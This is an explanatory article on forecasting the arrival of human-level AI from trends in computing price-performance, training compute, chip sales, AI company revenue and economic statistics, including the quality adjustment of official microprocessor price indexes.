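# Forecasting Human-Level AI from Hardware, Software and Economic Trends

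## What a trend-based forecast consists of

A trend-based forecast uses past measurements to estimate when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, will arrive. The forecaster takes a quantity that has grown for years, such as the computing speed that $1,000 buys, fits a curve to its history and extends the curve to the level at which human-level AI should become possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind from the 1970s on. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method to forecast human-level AI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Forecasters have since applied the method to the computing used to train AI systems, test scores, the revenue of AI companies and world economic output.

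Other ways to forecast a date for human-level AI include expert surveys and prediction markets, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also reviews. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting* contrasts trend extrapolation with a simpler method, which is to average a few similar past cases and assume the future will look much like them. Extrapolation is more demanding because the data must establish a rate of change as well as a level.

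### The classic argument

The simplest trend-based forecast has two premises, that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate and that the brain does a finite amount of computing. The conclusion is that on some future date an affordable machine will do as much computing as a brain, and that machines should be able to match people at about that time.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS by scaling up an estimate for the retina, and concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

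Every forecast of this kind has four parts: a measured series, a curve fitted to it, a threshold said to correspond to the target, and the assumption that the curve continues. In a forecast the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the series is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies, and the target is an AI that could replace those programmers. The figures below are the median estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group.

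| Part | Moravec, 1998 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Computing speed per $1,000 since 1900 | Speedup of programmers, now about 2x |
| Curve | Doubling about every 12 months by the late 1990s | The speedup minus one doubles every 5 months |
| Threshold | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 | A 20x speedup |
| Continuation | About three more decades of falling costs | The doubling time stays at 5 months |
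| Result | The 2020s | About 21 months after the estimate |

### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The pace is usually stated as a doubling time, D. A quantity that starts at N reaches N × 2^(t/D) after time t. With a doubling time of 18 months, it doubles about 6.7 times in ten years, growing about a hundredfold.

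An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, which takes about five years at an 18-month doubling time. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, or almost exactly ten doublings. Moravec reported that the computing available at a given cost rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. That is about ten doublings in the first forty years and twenty in the second, so the doubling time fell from four years to two.

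Charts of such series nearly always use a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same number, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, so it appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Moravec's series rises three orders of magnitude in its first forty years and six in the next forty, so it bends upward even on a log scale. He correctly interpreted this as faster-than-exponential growth.

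To get a date, divide the threshold by the present value, count the doublings in the answer and multiply by the doubling time:

wait = D × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

In 2009 Moravec estimated that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS. His estimate for the human brain was 10,000 times higher, a gap of 13.3 doublings. If computer speed doubled every 12 months, the pace he had seen in the late 1990s, closing the gap would take 13 years. It would take 20 years if each doubling took 18 months, and 30 years if each took 27 months. Moravec's own forecast in 2009 was 20 or 30 years.

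In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger. Suppose a quantity doubles in ten years, doubles again in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to twenty years, so the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. An exponential curve with the same first doubling has only quadrupled by then. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbola, as some have done to centuries of world output, has to conclude that the curve will fail before that date. Forecasters use the looser word "superexponential" for any growth that outpaces an exponential, whether or not it reaches infinity at a finite date.

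### Where each part can fail

The series may be badly measured, or it may measure the wrong thing. Coding uplift shows how much bad measurement can matter. Kokotajlo judged the starting value to be 2x, based on sources that disagree widely. He treats 1.04x, the low end of a study of programmers, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. With everything else in the forecast fixed, starting at 4x shortens the wait from 21 months to 13, and starting at 1.04x lengthens it to 44.

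The second, older problem is that the chart does not specify whose computing power is supposed to drive progress. The economist Robin Hanson put this question to Moravec in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson pointed out that if the typical researcher's machine was what counted, one could speed up AI greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. A price series for $1,000 computers is relevant only under a particular answer to Hanson's question.

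Choosing the curve can matter as much as measuring the data. Much recent work extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which means the horizon must at some point shoot up without limit. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential in December 2025 and left his other settings alone, his forecast for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. In the same model, a single parameter controls how far the curve departs from an exponential. METR, which measures these horizons, reports in its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter can move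 the date from 2028 to 2049. A few years of data can't settle its value, so the choice rests largely on theory.

The threshold is usually the weakest part. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recounts that his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, which adds ten years to a forecast at an 18-month doubling time. The same error shifts the date less when the trend is faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. With his four-month doubling time, that threefold cut brings the date forward by only about six months.

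A fast trend is no help, though, if no level of the series corresponds to the ability in question. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, makes this objection. It grants that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to which real-world ability until someone builds the system and looks. The brain-based forecasts support this to some extent. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded from a review of the evidence that affordable computers might already have matched the brain's processing power. No machine of 2016 could do most human work, so either the brain estimates were too low or hardware alone was not enough.

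The AI Futures Project is unsure that any finite time horizon would mark full automation of coding. It has therefore also run the forecast on coding uplift and on AI company revenue, and the resulting dates are close together. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose all the thresholds, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally leaned toward their existing views.

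A trend-based forecast also assumes that the trend will continue. AI progress can slow when chip production, investment or energy supplies stop growing at their old rate, and it can accelerate when AI begins to speed up AI research. Politics can interrupt it too, so the AI Futures Project now states its dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Changes in a trend are also hard to detect. By 2009, Moravec thought that the fall in computing costs had slowed since 1990, and he moved his forecast later. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

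### Which target, and so which date

Forecasters predict different levels of AI capability, and the names do not always make the differences clear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term, and its meaning varies the most. Most people use it to mean something close to human-level AI, in the sense of AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some surveys instead use "high-level machine intelligence", often defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter standard, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

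An automated coder is a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project considers it reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system might be poor at law or medicine. Forecasters care about it because it could speed up the research that leads to other AI capabilities.

Transformative AI is a target defined by consequences. Karnofsky introduced it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he meant it to include systems that lack many human abilities but have an enormous effect in a few fields. That wording leaves a lot to judgment, so later writers attached numbers to it:

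- Ajeya Cotra, whose definition appears in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, requires AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20–30% a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate.
- Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set a lower bar, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes as an increase of at least three to five times in the growth of total factor productivity. This is the output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain.

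*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines a related term, explosive growth, as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a recovery from a crash does not count as explosive growth.

One trend gives a different date for each of these. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If, for illustration, an automated coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year, human-level AI to $10 trillion and transformative AI to $100 trillion, the trend reaches these levels in late 2028, spring 2030 and around the end of 2031. Only the $100 trillion figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which extrapolated revenue until it made up most of the world economy and acknowledged that nobody knows what revenue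 would count as AGI. If revenue grew more slowly, the dates would be much further apart.

Moravec's forecast had the same feature with a single brain estimate. He thought in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would pass it in about a decade. Yet he dated humanlike robots to the 2020s, because he expected nobody to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine that did what any person can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish more generally between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. The gaps may be shorter for software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. On this view, a computer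 scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

Definitions do not explain every disagreement, however. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Much of this 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents reacted to the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment, but the question, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, was when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which depends on what machines can do. Once machines outperform people at every task, all occupations should meet that condition almost immediately.

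### Where economic statistics come in

One use of economic statistics in these forecasts is to adjust the input data for inflation. A series such as computing speed per dollar needs this adjustment because a dollar in 1950 was not worth the same as a dollar in 2020. The forecaster removes inflation with a price index, or deflator, which separates changes in price from changes in quantity. If a dollar buys 100 times as much computing after a decade in which general prices rose by 30%, the real improvement is 130-fold, and the doubling time is 17 months rather than the 18 months calculated from raw prices.

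People who expect human-level AI soon look for acceleration in economic output and productivity, and sceptics cite its absence. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains gross world product as the same idea applied to the whole planet, or the number of people times their average income. Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. At 3% growth the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in less than three. But measured growth depends on the price index, because real output is spending divided by that index. If spending on computers rises by 10% while their quality-adjusted price falls by 20%, real purchases have grown by 37.5%, but a statistician whose index misses the price fall will record only 10%.

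## Choosing and measuring a hardware trend

Moravec tracked the computing speed that $1,000 buys. A forecaster can also follow the number of transistors on a chip, the computing used to train the largest AI models, or the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold. Most recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute. The last three rates in the table are from its *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026.

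| Series | What it counts | Who collects it | Growth per year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | Switches on one chip | Chip makers | About 1.4x from 1971 to 2000, probably slower now | Price, speed, memory |
| Price-performance | Peak operations per second per dollar | Epoch AI | 1.49x since 2023 | Memory, communication between chips |
| Training compute | Total operations used to train a leading language model | Epoch AI | 5x since 2020 | Experiments, running the finished model |
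| Computing power sold | Peak speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter | Epoch AI | 2.5x since 2024 | Memory, communication, whether the chips are in use |

### What the four series count

Moore's law concerns transistors, the tiny switches that make up computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number fitting into a given area had doubled every year. A decade later he forecast slower growth, though sources differ on the rate. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives his revised doubling time as 18 months, while *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives it as 24 months.

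The chips fit the slower figure. The first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives this as 34% a year, using a logarithmic rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Economists often report growth this way. The ordinary rate is 40%. Compounding 34% as if it were an ordinary rate gives about 4,900-fold growth over those 29 years, when the true figure was 18,000-fold.

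Adding transistors does not always make a computer proportionally faster. Until about 2004, engineers could pack more transistors into the same area without raising the chip's power consumption, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. When that ended, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds. Nordhaus found that computer performance outgrew Moore's law by 18% a year between 1982 and 2001. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the performance of ordinary computers' central processors has grown more slowly than Moore's law since about 2000, and saw signs that Moore's law itself was slowing. Transistor counts are also a poor guide to how many AI chips the world can make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory.

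Price-performance is closer to what a forecaster needs because it includes price. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types, and divides by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. To calculate speed, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Otherwise, a chip would seem to improve whenever its users switched to shorter, less precise numbers.

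Epoch AI estimates training compute as the total number of operations in each large training run. The run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI has listed it as the largest known.

The sales series converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. These companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so the figures are estimates. For Nvidia, the researchers start from revenue, use the company's comments to investors to divide it among chip types, and then convert the results from fiscal to calendar quarters.

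Both the price-performance and the sales series use the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets, which chips seldom reach. In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, 20 H100s run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). Each step takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but communication between chips adds more delay. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, therefore models how AI systems run with separate limits for arithmetic, memory, network capacity and delay.

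In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes memory and communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only operations would have badly underestimated that year's growth in the number of AI workers the world could run.

### Series that reach back to hand calculation

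The AI chip series cover only a few years. Checking whether computing has improved steadily over a longer period requires comparing machines that did very different jobs. Nordhaus made the most careful attempt, covering 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006.

His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He linked later machines to this unit through a chain of measures. Early calculators could do little but add, so he compared their addition times. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND that combines calculation time, memory, word length and the time needed to move data in and out. For later machines he used benchmarks, which measure how long each computer takes to run a set of standard programs.

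Errors can build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked one end against the other with a formula of Moravec's that works for both people and computers:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator measures the information each operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation when seven in eight are additions. Nordhaus's reference person takes 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. A colleague then timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by the formula and 410 billion times by the chained index, and a 15% difference is tiny on this scale.

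Nordhaus based the cost of a computation on what a machine costs to own and run. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, added estimated operating costs, and removed general inflation. The cost of a computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. The table converts his logarithmic rates for each period into ordinary ones.

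| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01x | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57x | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53x | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44x | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24x | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10x | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84x | 14 months |

Someone who extended the 1975–1985 rate for another 20 years would have expected a 75-fold improvement. At the rates Nordhaus later measured, the gain was about 700,000-fold. These rates are much faster than those in official price indexes for computers.

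Moravec's simpler series divides each machine's speed by its price. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) credits students in a 1994 computer architecture class with the data for 1987 to 1994. Moravec justified using speed alone on the grounds that memory had kept pace with it, at about one megabyte per MIPS. He reasoned that customers consider whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory. Forecasters can no longer assume that balance, because in the AI chip example above, memory takes hundreds of times longer than arithmetic.

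Moravec and Nordhaus disagree about the early decades. Moravec reported a thousandfold gain by 1940, but Nordhaus estimates that even the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he finds a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The data are poor. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented. The disagreement matters for forecasting because Moravec's smooth upward curve suggests that the acceleration will continue, whereas a single jump in the 1940s would not.

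Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each technology runs out of room to improve and a new one then takes over, so that the overall trend outlives them all. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve he fitted has an exponent that itself grows exponentially:

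calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900, 2.5 billion in 2000 and about 10¹⁶ in 2023. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Kurzweil used the formula again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

Kurzweil built his series from famous machines, which often became famous because they were far ahead of their rivals, so it may not show what an ordinary buyer could get. With only 49 points for a century, a few choices can also change the curve's shape. Kurzweil also changed units partway through. From 2000 on, he counted the simpler calculations that a simulated neural network needs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of a conventional processor. He estimated that this switch was worth about six years of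 progress. A forecaster who joins two series like this should show the size of the jump separately, so that readers don't mistake it for growth.

The three histories also share some of their data. The source list for a later version of Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's data file and one of his books. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces much of the data in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study to Moravec. John McCallum's collection appears not to draw directly on Moravec, and it shows computing per dollar, measured in MIPS, rising tenfold every 5.6 years. This is close to the five years in Nordhaus's earlier version, which gives some reassurance about the trend since the 1940s.

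### How spending fills the gap

Price-performance measures how much computing a fixed budget buys, but AI budgets have been growing quickly. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, a company that wants five times as much computing as the year before has to spend about 3.4 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 implies that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in training compute.

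This check is fairly loose, because the figures cover different years and replacing 1.49 with an older estimate of 1.3 gives 4.6, which is also within Epoch AI's 90% interval of four to six. With either estimate, spending accounts for most of the growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises a thousandfold in a little over four years. If budgets stopped growing and only price-performance improved, the same gain would take 17 years.

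The chip sales data show the same pattern. In 2025 dollars, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price-performance data rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending grew about 16-fold and performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, so buyers got about 40 times as much computing power.

Training compute has been growing faster than total sales, partly because developers can devote a larger share of their chips to one training run and let it run for longer, but neither can increase indefinitely. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the computing available to everyone grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the total doubles every year and would rise from 1% to 100% in less than seven years. The two rates also cover different periods, so part of the gap may reflect the earlier start of the training series.

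Falling spending can also offset gains in computing per dollar. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, recounts that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. A plot of computing per dollar over those three decades would have shown enormous growth, even though AI programs had gained almost no computing power.

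The choice of series therefore depends on what the forecaster thinks is holding AI back. If progress comes from larger and larger training runs, training compute is the natural choice, but extending the trend means predicting budgets as well as chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It is hard to see how either could keep that up for decades, since investment by the largest cloud companies was already on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Price-performance is a better guide to when a machine with a given amount of computing will cost less than a human worker, which was Moravec's question.

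### How the window and the metric change the answer

Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences over a long forecast. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, put the growth in price-performance at 1.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's newer figure is 1.49-fold. The faster rate gives about four times as much improvement after ten years (54-fold against 14-fold) and about 60 times as much after thirty (157,000-fold against 2,600-fold). A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one.

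Both estimates come from Epoch AI, but their methods differ. The older one uses the release prices of leading chips, adds each chip's share of the cost of the server and its connections, and adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The newer one leaves out the server, gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent more, and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

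A comparison of two chips suggests, though only weakly, that much of the gap comes from method rather than the different starting dates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That is 49% a year over nine years, the same as the rate in the newer series, which begins only in 2023. A forecaster pricing a whole data center should probably prefer the older approach, because servers and networks cost money too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a rate in between, 1.35 times a year.

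Even a single method leaves a wide range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the newer figure runs from 36% to 66% growth a year, and after ten years those two rates lead to results that differ by a factor of about seven. The difference between growing at 30% and 49% a year is smaller.

The interval is wide partly because price-performance improves in steps. Once a chip is on sale, its price changes slowly: the H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025. The average jumps when buyers move to a new generation. From early 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and its close relatives, the average rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. These are the forecasts that someone could make from parts of the same three years of data, with the older estimate for comparison:

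| Data used | Growth per year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06x | 1.8x | 6x |
| Rahman's older estimate | 1.3x | 14x | 2,600x |
| All of 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 54x | 157,000x |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | 2x | 1,000x | 1 billion x |

The full window is better than either half, but it still contains only one complete generation change. The window starts in a flat stretch and ends just after a jump. The fitting method also matters. Epoch AI gets 49% by fitting a line through all twelve quarters, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Epoch AI also uses one price for most chips throughout, which misses later discounts and makes the steps look sharper than they were. The safest comparison is between chips from several successive generations at the same stage, such as their first year on sale.

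The measured growth rate of chip sales also depends on the period chosen, in this case because demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge. For Nvidia chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth may have slowed further in some of the latest data, but Epoch AI notes that the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in large numbers.

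Longer windows smooth out these steps, but they can hide a lasting change. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years over the 25 years to 2015. For 2011 to 2017, it found a pace of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and also found a slowdown, but dated it to the mid-2010s.

Their results also depend on what counts as performance. Around 2005, processors' speed on a single task began to improve more slowly, but the number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept growing at the old rate for another decade because chip makers were adding more cores, which work in parallel. Nordhaus found a similar problem with two benchmarks for personal computers. On the same 30 machines, released over 11 months, one showed performance per dollar improving by 46% a year and the other by 27%. He asked the publishers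 of both benchmarks about the difference, and they could not explain it.

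## How price statistics record the falling cost of computing

Nordhaus found that computing became cheaper much faster than official price indexes for computers showed. Governments use those indexes to calculate real output and productivity. The reliability of these figures depends on how well statisticians separate changes in computers' prices from changes in their quality.

### From spending to real output

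In the United States, two agencies share the calculation:

1. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices for specific products. Its Producer Price Index (PPI) covers what domestic producers charge, and its Consumer Price Index (CPI) covers what households pay, including for imports.
2. When a product changes, a BLS analyst estimates how much of the price difference reflects quality and removes that part.
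3. The BLS averages the remaining price changes into an index.
4. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, divides sales by the index to get real output. It relies mainly on the PPI for manufacturers' output and on the CPI for consumer goods.
5. The BLS compares real output with the labor, capital and materials that went into it, which gives productivity.

If the analyst adjusts too little for improved quality in the second step, measured real output is too low. Schneider's BLS presentation, *Quality Adjustment Overview*, lists the analyst's options. If the old and new products are comparable, the analyst compares their prices directly. If they differ in ways the analyst can value, the analyst adjusts for the difference using either the cost of the change or a statistical estimate of its worth. If they are too different, the analyst can find out what the new product would have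 cost in the previous period, or impute a price change.

### Following identical products or pricing their features

The BLS uses the matched-model method, which compares the prices of identical products in two periods. It records how the price of every chip on sale in both periods changed, then averages the changes. Nobody has to judge quality, because the products are the same. The method works when better products force down the prices of older ones. If a $200 chip drops to $100 because a rival twice as fast arrives at $200, the index correctly falls by half.

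A strict matched-model index compares prices only for the same product over time, so it misses quality improvements when sellers introduce better products without cutting the prices of old ones. In 2015 Intel introduced its i5-6400 processor at $182. In 2017 it replaced that chip with the i5-7400, which cost the same and had an 11% higher base speed. The index records no change. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) found that such improvements were widespread. Among Intel chips priced between $200 and $299, the average benchmark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. If the typical price within that range stayed the same, the cost of a given amount of performance fell by about 10% a year.

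A matched-model index, which follows only the models on sale in both periods, can also exaggerate a fall in prices. New models sometimes enter the market at a high price for their quality, and old ones leave it at a low price. The index misses the increase that buyers face when they move from an old model to a new one.

The hedonic method estimates what each feature of a product is worth by regressing price on features. An old regression in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* put an extra megahertz of processor speed at $3.53 and an extra megabyte of memory at $1.69. Suppose a $1,500 computer replaces a $1,400 model and has 100 more megahertz and 64 more megabytes. The extra features are worth $461, so the new machine would have cost $1,039 at the old quality. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 26%, although the sticker price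 rose by 7%.

A common variant pools the products of two periods in one regression:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d (in the second period only)

The term d measures the price change that performance does not explain, and the quality-adjusted price change is e^d − 1. The estimate includes new models as soon as they appear, even if the prices of existing models never change.

The result depends on which features the regression includes. If it leaves out built-in graphics, the index misses improvements in graphics. The index can also overstate improvement. The fastest chips in a given year often have more memory and other expensive extras, so a regression that includes only speed attributes their whole price premium to speed. It then overvalues the gain when all chips become faster the following year.

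### The dispute over Intel's prices

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that the official index had missed most of the fall in microprocessor prices. They collected Intel's list prices for desktop chips and ran a hedonic regression on each pair of adjacent years from 2000 to 2013. They measured each chip's quality by its score on the SPEC benchmarks, which time a set of standard tasks, and used only prices from the chip's first year on sale. They also tried measuring quality by technical features such as clock speed instead.

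| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | −48% a year | −26% a year | −6% a year |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores | −42% a year | −46% a year | −42% a year |
| Hedonic, technical features | −41% a year | −18% a year | −14% a year |

In an earlier version of their paper, Byrne and colleagues found that microprocessor prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, against 8% in the official index. Suppose buyers spend $1 billion on microprocessors every year. After five years at the official rate, prices are at 0.92⁵, or 66% of their starting level, and the $1 billion counts as $1.5 billion of real output. At 43% a year, prices are at 6% of their starting level, and the $1 billion counts as $16.6 billion, about eleven times as much.

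The gap opened when Intel changed its pricing. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving large customers unlisted discounts. In either case, an index that tracks the list prices of identical chips shows little change.

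Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, replied in the BLS's own journal. They repeated the calculation and got a similar fall of 45% a year, but showed that the result depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. The version that Byrne and colleagues preferred times one task at a time, so extra cores barely raise the score. Three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores scored almost the same on it, at 71 to 73, yet cost $117, $339 and $999. The last column of this table shows how much real output the same spending would represent after five years at each rate.

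| Measure of quality | Fall in price per year, 2009–2013 | Real output after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Official index | 6.6% | 1.4x |
| Nine measures together | 8.8% | 1.6x |
| Benchmark running many tasks at once | 30% | 5.9x |
| Benchmark running one task | 45% | 20x |

Sawyer and So ran all 512 combinations of their nine measures. The average fall was 14%, and the single-task benchmark alone gave the steepest fall.

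The 45% figure is probably too high. In the regression by Byrne and colleagues for 2010 and 2011, a chip with 10% more performance sold for about 28% more, so the method counted a general 10% increase in chip performance as a 28% increase in quality. A simpler calculation from other numbers in their paper gives a fall of about 31% a year in the price of performance. It combines a 29% annual rise in the performance of new chips on the many-task benchmark after 2004 with an 11% annual fall in their list prices from 2000 to 2013. The result is close to what Sawyer and So found with the same type of benchmark.

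The nine-measure regression probably errs in the other direction. In three of the four pairs of years, its coefficients imply that a chip became slightly worse if it gained 10% on both benchmarks and its other listed features stayed the same. The regression would therefore not count doing more work per clock cycle as an improvement. Together with the figure of about 10% from Intel's mid-priced chips, this evidence supports a range of perhaps 10% to 30% a year, which is still wide enough that its two ends would give very different long-term forecasts.

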